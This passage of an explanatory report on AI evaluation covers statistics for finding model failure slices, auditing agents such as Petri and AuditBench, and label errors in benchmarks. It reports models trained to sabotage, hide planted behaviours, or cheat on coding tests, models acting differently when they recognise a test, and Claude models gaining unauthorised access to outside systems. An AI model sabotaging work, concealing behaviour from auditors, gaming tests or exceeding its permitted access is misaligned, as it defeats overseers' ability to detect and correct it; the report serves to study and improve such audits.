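Here δ is the true difference, c is the minimum of 0.10, p₀ is the error rate outside the slice, and π is the slice's share of the cases. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. With a 15-point difference and p₀ at 40%, the formula gives about 280 holdout cases if half of them belong to the slice, but about 3,600 if only 2% do. A developer would need still more cases for the slice to pass the discovery stage.

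Medical audits have the same difficulty. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of models that read heart ultrasounds, found differences between racial and ethnic groups, but they were not statistically significant even before correction for multiple tests. The dataset had too few patients outside the white group.

The total number of patients can also overstate how much evidence there is. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that how often a model misses a disease can be measured only in patients who have it. A group of 500 patients with ten cases of the disease gives ten chances to observe a miss. Roy and colleagues audited simulated patient records and found that the number of significant results for a characteristic, such as income or housing, correlated more strongly with how its gap compared with the smallest gap the test could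 detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with the size of the gap alone (0.56). They also note that an audit gives the same clean result whether the model treats groups equally, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to test.

A large test set can make both search and testing practical. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on detecting enlarged hearts, using a test set of 22,281 chest X-rays. Their search produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images, and accuracy differed significantly in 11 of them. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, which is calculated from fewer images, differed significantly in seven.

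### The same trade-off when language models propose the patterns

Language models can now propose and investigate patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods that relied on the investigating model's judgement instead of statistical tests. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

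The team then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for related patterns. This brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

One possible reason is that the auditor must set a maximum number of patterns in advance. The correction measures evidence with e-values, which are larger when chance is a worse explanation. In its basic form, with a 10% target, a single strong pattern needs an e-value of 200 if the auditor allows for 20 patterns, and 1,000 if the auditor allows for 100. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, bases its threshold on the number of patterns it actually tests. It found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

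## Auditing agents for language models and the behaviours they miss

Slice discovery methods search an existing labelled dataset. Language models hold open-ended conversations, so no dataset can contain everything a user might write, and many replies have no single correct label. Developers therefore use auditing agents. An agent writes a prompt, reads the model's reply and uses it to choose the next prompt. It may also have tools that inspect the model's internal activity. At the end, it reports the behaviours it suspects.

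### Why coverage depends on the prompts

An auditing agent can find a behaviour only if one of its prompts triggers that behaviour. Suppose a model flatters people who say they work for one particular company and is honest with everyone else. An agent that never claims to work there could hold 10,000 conversations without seeing the flattery. If one in 200 of its conversations included that claim, it would need about 600 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the flattery. The agent would also have to recognise the flattery, and a single warm reply looks normal until it is compared with the reply another person gets.

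Some tools start from a list of scenarios. One is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Each scenario is described in a short seed instruction. An auditor model develops the seed into a conversation with the tested model over several turns, playing the user and simulating any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then summarises the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. Users can write their own seeds, but the seeds largely determine what Petri can find.

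The auditor model can also limit the search by refusing to take part. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system for testing whether AI agents will help with serious real-world harm. It argues that existing auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get harmful work out of the model, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too low. A low score may therefore reflect the auditor's refusal and be weak evidence that the model is safe.

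### How often agents find a planted behaviour

As with image models, researchers can count an agent's misses only if they know what it should have found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, making four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in all. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. The team also trained the models not to disclose their behaviour.

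The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and was instructed to identify the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to give ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched. The team tried 13 tool configurations and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

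In the simplest configuration, the agent could only chat with the model and set its general instructions. The other 12 each added one tool. Three of these tools changed how the model produced text:

- **Prefilling** lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion** makes the model continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation.

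The team also built an assisted version of each, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
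| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the agent failed in 42% of runs. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5%, close to the 36% of planted slices that Domino found, so a clean report from such an agent would be similarly weak evidence.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one of the models with that behaviour. If every run had a 35.5% chance of success, five independent runs would find a behaviour 89% of the time. With a one in 16 chance, they would find it only 28% of the time. Repeating an audit therefore helps least with behaviours that the agent's usual prompts don't bring out.

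Petri had a lower average than chat alone but was better at detecting some behaviours. The agent could chat with the model and read the 50 most concerning or bizarre of roughly 318 transcripts that Petri had produced beforehand. It identified models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. The team used Petri's default seeds, which mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and weren't designed to cover every kind of problem.

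Results also depended on how the team had planted the behaviour. Half the models were trained on thousands of documents describing it, and half on example conversations. Assisted text completion succeeded in 82.6% and 86.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the other half. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when it continues raw text. Training data rarely describes a fault nobody has noticed, so the lower figure may be more realistic for this tool.

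The tools had an average success rate of 22.2% on the hardest of the four groups. Nine of the 12 tools did worse there than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To judge the tools separately from the agent, they used a language model that had been told the planted behaviour to assess whether individual tool outputs revealed it or would lead an investigator towards it. This task is much easier than the agent's, because the agent has to work out the behaviour itself.

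The agent sometimes barely used a good tool. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the reply with words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions did better because the helper model supplied the variety that the agent's own prompts lacked.

Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as when it had only chat. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent almost never raised it when it had only chat, and none of the 14 planted behaviours involved self-preservation.

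Honesty steering performed worse. It adds a pattern to the model's internal activity that should make its answers more honest, but steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features, returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a useful lead, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but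 the agent took it for flattery.

When an agent does follow up a lead, the same kind of tool can make a large difference. The sparse autoencoder raised success on the model sceptical of AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight, because its features pointed to AI policy. Assisted user sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, so the agent claimed to work for different AI companies and compared the replies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs this way, while none of the tools that inspect the model's internals helped.

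Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. But on the two groups that were best at concealing their behaviour, the rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

### What the AuditBench rates leave uncertain

Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so these rates may understate what a current agent could find. Sheshadri and colleagues think the advantage of assisted tools may shrink as agents improve. They don't report the same tests with a stronger auditor, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Developers also use stronger auditors on stronger models, which may be harder to audit.

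The test is easier than a real audit in other ways. The agent knows that each model has a planted behaviour, so it never has to decide whether a model is sound. It also gets ten guesses and succeeds if one is right. A developer would have to investigate all ten, and the benchmark doesn't measure that work. When Madras and colleagues checked the patterns reported by language models, they found that false alarms can be very common.

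Planted behaviours may also differ from ones that arise naturally. Narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues say this may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. But some planted behaviours may be too weak to test the agent fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The main results come from Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Even so, some apparent misses in tests of this kind may come from a failure to plant the behaviour.

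The benchmark's first version also contained a fault that nobody had planted, so an agent that reported it would have received no credit. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviour, they found that in 2,240 of them the model had run past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message. They traced this to an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

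### An audit under production conditions

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They prepared five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three would sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it, and two were harmless. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, several times as many as in AuditBench. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

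The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs at least a 97% chance of being a saboteur and each of the two harmless models less than 50%. But the automated report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

The agent had triggered the sabotage, and the judge almost always flagged it correctly in individual transcripts, but the overall report left it out and the average scores barely moved. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is then 3.06, which looks much like a harmless model's. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A similar approach might reveal a failure slice that hardly affects overall accuracy.

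The automated audit had an unusually difficult comparison to make because the two harmless models also misbehaved more than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that a comparison with the public version would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the sabotage was overt, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage.

### Newer versions of Petri and models that notice tests

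Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions covering situations such as several AI agents colluding, bringing the total to 181. It also addressed the problem that a language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

To make the conversations more realistic, Anthropic rewrote many of the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unstated awareness of being tested.

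As a side effect of the greater realism, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material. Some models missed these opportunities, so a better score in the new version could mean that a model had not noticed them.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Petri also now works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Both additions could improve on Petri's results in AuditBench, which used the first version. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent nonprofit has taken over Petri's development. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

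Test awareness has remained a problem in Anthropic's audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for inspecting the model's internals review the audit transcripts. A judge concluded that in 43% of them the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust a good audit result.

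Inspecting a model's internals might eventually solve this, since it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this work more weight because it fears that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

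### How developers report a good audit

Developers publish audit results in system cards, technical reports that accompany new models. In its summaries, Anthropic compares each model with others. It calls Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and calls Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression on overall misaligned behavior".

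This wording suits the method, because Anthropic says Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms. They depend on how many seeds could trigger each behaviour, which is a largely arbitrary choice, so a score of 0.1 for deception doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in ten. But readers can easily take "most aligned to date" to describe all of a model's behaviour, when it covers only what the audit could trigger and recognise. If the seeds miss a behaviour that two models share, both get good scores, and comparing them won't reveal it.

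In 2026, Anthropic missed a real incident when it searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests. It used an agentic search to scan about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

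The audits had found the underlying tendencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three July incidents and a separate one in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had already described both tendencies. Knowing that a model has such a tendency is not enough to predict how often the tendency will cause harm in use.

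## What a representative test set can measure

A representative test set consists of labelled cases drawn at random, or with known chances of selection, from the cases the model will handle in use. It gives the overall error rate within a known margin and puts an upper limit on the size of any undiscovered failure slice.

### Random samples and the margin of error

In a random sample, a case has the same chance of selection whether or not the model fails on it. Luck will make the sample's error rate a little too high or too low, but over many samples the rates would average out to the true one, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is

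p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. If the hospital's 2,000 X-rays are a random sample and the detector gets 100 of them wrong, its error rate is 5%, give or take about one percentage point. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

No such formula applies to a search for errors. Suppose a model fails on 5% of cases, and a reviewer is twice as likely to pick a failure as a success. Failures will make up about 9.5% of the reviewed cases. Applying the formula anyway to 100 cases would give an interval of roughly 4% to 15%, which still contains the true rate. With 10,000 cases, the interval would be 8.9% to 10.1%, which excludes the true rate, so reviewing more cases makes the wrong estimate look precise. The reviewer can't correct the estimate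 without knowing how strongly the selection favoured failures.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed the effect of an unrepresentative sample using real conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. Companies can easily make the same mistake, because conversations often reach a human grader after a complaint or an automatic flag.

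The interval also depends on what the cases are meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

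Finally, the simple formula treats cases as independent. ChestX-ray14 has more than three X-rays per patient on average, and a model that misreads one of a patient's X-rays may well misread another. When errors cluster in this way, the formula gives too small a margin of error.

### When the sample contains no errors

If the model gets every case right, p̂ is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. A better limit comes from asking how high the true error rate p could be before a perfect sample became unlikely. The chance of no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives

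p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on 300 random cases has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake only 4.9% of the time.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to a test set, because errors that the graders overlook aren't counted.

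The rule doesn't apply to a clean report from an auditing agent, because the agent's conversations aren't a random sample of real ones.

### How few cases a slice gets

In a test set of 5,000 cases, a slice that makes up 1% of the set has only about 50 cases. If the model gets 35 of 50 right, its observed accuracy on the slice is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The usual formula is also less reliable for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion p̂ is

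(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing after a perfect score. The table applies it to slices of different sizes in a random test set of 5,000.

| Share of the test set | Expected cases | 95% interval if observed accuracy is 70% | Upper limit on the error rate if the model makes no errors |
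|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 66–74% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 250 | 64–75% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50 | 56–81% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 40–89% | 26% |

The last column uses the rule of three, except in the bottom row, which needs the exact calculation because ten cases are too few for the approximation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same use of the rule in drug safety, where researchers apply it separately to age and gender groups.

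Fifty cases are enough to confirm a severe failure. If the model is 95% accurate overall and the interval for its accuracy on the slice is 56% to 81%, it almost certainly does worse on the slice. But if it gets 45 of the 50 right, the interval is 79% to 96%, so it may do much worse on the slice or no worse at all. These intervals are valid only if the developer chose the slice before seeing its results, because the worst of many slices will often look bad by chance. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within five points takes about 320 cases from the slice. Finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 32,000 cases.

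### Oversampling rare groups

If developers can recognise members of a group before labelling them, they can deliberately collect more. In stratified sampling, they divide all the cases into groups called strata, draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its share of the whole population:

overall error rate = Σ (N_h / N) · p̂_h

N_h is the number of cases in stratum h, N is the number in the whole population and p̂_h is the error rate in the sample from that stratum. The variance of this estimate is approximately

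Σ (N_h / N)² · p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h

where n_h is the number of labelled cases from the stratum. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays come from a portable scanner and the hospital can afford to label 5,000 X-rays. A random sample of that size would contain about 50 portable X-rays, but the hospital chooses to label 500 of them and 4,500 others. The detector is right on 350 of the portable X-rays (70%) and 4,320 of the others (96%).

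The unweighted accuracy would be 93.4%, which is too low because portable X-rays make up a tenth of the sample. The weighted accuracy is

0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 96% = 95.7%

The margin of error for portable X-rays, the rare group, falls from 13 points to four. The margin for overall accuracy is 0.57 points, almost the same as the 0.56 from a simple random sample of the same size.

If a hospital cared only about the overall figure, the most efficient way to divide its labels would be Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In this example, it would assign only about 115 labels to portable X-rays.

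Stratifying by scanner requires a record of which scanner took each image. The hospital could not have directly oversampled collapsed lungs without chest drains, because nobody had recorded drains, but it could have used a program to guess which X-rays showed them and stratified by those guesses. The overall estimate would remain unbiased even if many guesses were wrong, since the hospital would know how many X-rays were in each guessed group. To measure accuracy on undrained lungs, the hospital would still need a radiologist to check the sampled images for drains, and it would have to weight the images according to their chances of selection.

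### Getting more from each label

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same precision with fewer of them. One is active testing, which gives cases a higher chance of selection if another model predicts that the tested model will get them wrong. This resembles a search for errors, but every case keeps a known chance of selection above zero, so a weighted average can undo the preference:

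overall error rate = (1 / N) · Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the model gets labelled case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that case i was sampled. A case with a one in ten chance of being sampled counts as ten cases.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues used a version of this weighting for cases drawn one after another in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). On text-classification tasks, their estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than estimates from the same number of random cases, even when the model choosing the cases was much smaller than the model under test. Wrong labels in the dataset caused the clearest exception.

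Weighting becomes unstable when the predictions are badly wrong. If the guiding model predicts with high confidence that a case is easy, the case gets a very low chance of selection. If it enters the sample anyway and the tested model fails on it, that single failure may count as hundreds. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptations of the method to models that write out their answers did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The paper's alternative uses a smaller model to answer each question ten times, then groups the questions into strata by how much those answers disagree. Strata with more disagreement get relatively more labels. This reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by an average of 22.9%.

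Prediction-powered estimates keep a random sample but combine it with an automatic grader's verdicts on all the cases:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (human label − prediction) over the labelled cases

Suppose an automatic grader marks 8% of a company's conversations as failures. Humans grade a random sample of 1,000 from all the conversations. The grader marks 82 of these as failures and the humans mark 52, so the grader overstates the sample's failure rate by three percentage points. The corrected estimate for all the conversations is 8% − 3% = 5%.

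How many human labels the grader replaces depends on how often it and the humans disagree. If the grader wrongly flagged 35 of the 1,000 conversations and missed five real failures, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 from the human labels alone. The company would have needed about 1,260 human labels to get the same precision without the grader.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased even when the grader's predictions are biased, including when evaluators multiply them by any fixed weight. But a poor grader does little to reduce the human annotation needed. When the predictions carry no information, the sample-size formulas that Poulet et al. (2026) derived for these estimates in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* reduce to the ordinary ones. The conversations that humans grade also still have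 to be a random sample. As Kawano and colleagues point out, if humans mostly grade conversations that drew complaints, the correction reflects the grader's mistakes on those conversations and not on the rest.

These methods partly use the same information, so their benefits overlap. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared them on datasets where humans had already judged every answer. Dividing answers into ten strata by automatic score, and labelling them in proportion to each stratum's size, reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% on three collections of human preferences. After that, even the best possible linear correction for the predictions would have removed only another 1% to 5%.

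Moving labels to the strata where the scores seemed uncertain was riskier. It helped with 13 of 19 question-answering systems and nearly halved the squared error for one of them. For another system, the scores were almost perfect in the top tenth of answers, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five. Humans accepted only 77% of those answers, and the squared error rose by 72%. A failure slice that the automatic grader misses would get few labels for the same reason. The team recommends starting with proportional sampling and a plain weighted average of the human labels.

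### Borrowing strength and hiding a slice

Evaluators who report results for many small groups can also improve noisy estimates by pulling them towards the overall pattern. Kawano and colleagues developed a method of this kind that improved on separate estimates for each group in both of their datasets. In its simplest form, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the result expected from the other groups. The weight on the group's own result is

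γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is how much true performance varies between groups and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result.

This works well when groups differ moderately, but it can hide an isolated failure. The slice with 50 cases and 70% accuracy has a d of 0.0042. If groups usually differ from an expected accuracy of 95% by about three points, σ² is 0.0009 and γ is only 0.18, so the adjusted accuracy would be about 91%. Most groups with a result of 70% would have scored low by chance, but a real failure slice would get the same adjustment. Evaluators who use this method to look for failures should also report the unadjusted results.

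### Do averages hide the failures that matter?

Eyuboglu and colleagues recommend representative test sets as a safeguard, but the average score on such a set can hide failure slices, as in the earlier example with 95.3% overall accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that results on held-out test data can be "falsely reassuring".

The objection is right that an average can't identify a failure slice. But a hidden slice still adds its errors to the total, and that limits its size. Suppose a slice makes up a share p of all cases and the model has an error rate of e on it. If the error rate on everything else is r, the total error rate is

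E = p · e + (1 − p) · r

Since r can't be negative, p · e can't exceed E. Developers can tighten this by subtracting the errors that belong to slices they have already found. If U is the error that remains, an undiscovered slice outside the known ones must satisfy

p · e ≤ U, so p ≤ U / e

Suppose a model has a total error rate of 4% and known slices account for 2.5 points of it. The remaining 1.5 points limit the size of any undiscovered slice.

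| Error rate on the undiscovered slice | Largest possible share of cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% |

These figures don't account for sampling error. If the 1.5 points come from 75 errors in a random sample of 5,000, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1.8 points, and a slice on which the model fails half the time could make up about 3.7% of cases. If they come from nine errors in a sample of 600, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 2.8 points, and the slice could make up 5.7%.

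The bound doesn't depend on a tool's discovery rate, and it doesn't require anyone to describe the slice or recognise it in a row of images. It applies to every possible slice at once, so it needs no correction for the number of slices. Undiscovered slices that don't overlap can together account for at most the same 1.5 points.

This bound is loose, however, because it allows every unexplained error to belong to one slice. The hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied missed 1.9% of fractures. From that figure alone, a type of fracture that it missed 10% of the time could have made up as much as 19% of all fractures. Cervical fractures account for about 1.1 of the 1.9 percentage points, and setting them aside lowers the limit for any other type missed 10% of the time to about 8%. The detector did miss 10% of subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total.

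Developers have to be strict about which errors they count as explained. If they dismiss errors on blurry images as unavoidable without measuring how the model does on blurry images in general, they may miss a failure slice.

They should also calculate the bound separately for each kind of case that matters. If the hospital's detector misses 42 of the 200 collapsed lungs, its overall error rate can still be 5%, because the other 1,800 X-rays are mostly easy. Among the collapsed lungs, the error rate is 21%, which should worry the hospital even if nobody has thought of chest drains.

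### Tighter limits for chosen attributes

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) generalises the idea by estimating the worst average loss over all groups that make up at least a share α of the population. The smallest α for which this loss is still acceptable is a "certificate of robustness", because the model performs acceptably on every group at least that large.

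If a group can consist of any cases, the worst group is a collection of the model's errors, and the certificate reduces to U / e with no errors explained. Li and colleagues get tighter limits by considering only groups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race. They first predict the model's error from those attributes, then average the predictions over the share α of cases where predicted error is highest. The method covers all combinations of the attributes without needing a list of them. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, errors varied considerably between combinations of age and race, in ways that neither attribute showed alone.

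The certificate covers only the attributes someone chose. A hospital that chose age, sex and scanner type would get no assurance about how the model performs on patients with or without chest drains, except to the extent that drains correlated with those attributes.

### Small groups and cases outside the sample

A slice can be small enough to fall well within the bound and still cause serious harm. The four missed collapsed lungs in patients lying flat added 0.2 percentage points to the detector's error rate. At that rate, the detector would miss 100 collapsed lungs a year in a hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays annually.

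The bound counts every error equally. If missing one of these patients does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the slice's 0.2 points do as much harm as 20 points of ordinary error. Labelling more random X-rays would measure the 5% error rate more precisely, but it wouldn't rule out such a slice, because 0.2 of those 5 points could still come from it. To rule it out, the hospital would have to explain nearly all the detector's errors or test that group directly.

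The bound also applies only to the population the sample came from. A slice that makes up 1% of cases and has a 50% error rate adds half a percentage point to the overall error rate. At another hospital where the slice makes up 10% of cases, it adds five points. Developers can recalculate the overall error rate by putting the slice's new share into the stratified formula, but only if they have already discovered and measured the slice.

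Users of a language model can deliberately change the mixture of inputs it receives. A prompt that makes the model misbehave may be extremely rare in a random sample of conversations, but someone who discovers it can send it every time. Some cases may also be missing entirely from the sampled population. A random sample of X-rays from adults, however large, gives no upper bound on how often the detector fails on children.

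## How test sets go wrong

A random sample gives a trustworthy error rate only if its labels are correct and it is drawn from the cases the model will face in use. Many widely used test sets don't meet one or both of these conditions, and you can't tell from the final score.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged case to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half the flagged labels failed this check. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. ImageNet, a photograph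 collection long used to rank image classifiers, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000. Only about half of those had one clear correct answer. For the rest, the workers saw both of the suggested objects, saw neither, or couldn't agree.

Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models, but a small change in the test set would. If the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%, a small network called ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Most of the wrong labels were systematic confusions between similar things, like mistaking a tiger for a cheetah, and larger models had learned to reproduce them. On the mislabelled images, larger models agreed with the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected label less often.

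Tests for language models have similar problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. These are the results for five of the benchmarks:

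| Benchmark | Faulty questions found | Share of models' apparent errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| TabFact (facts from tables) | 30 of 200 | 75% |
| MMLU (high-school maths only) | 2 of 270 | 5% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 10% |

The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty questions in GSM8K at 5%, but its detailed counts come to 9%.

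About half of the errors that the best models still made on GSM8K were real. Developers had blamed these remaining errors on bad questions and had begun to drop the benchmark because they thought the best models had mastered it. With the faulty questions removed, Vendrow and colleagues could see failure slices in benchmarks that people had considered solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number, and did so on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time.

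Corrections can also introduce errors. In another project, MMLU-Redux, 14 experts rechecked part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The two projects had 100 maths questions in common and disagreed about one. According to Vendrow and colleagues, an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Coding tests that reject correct work

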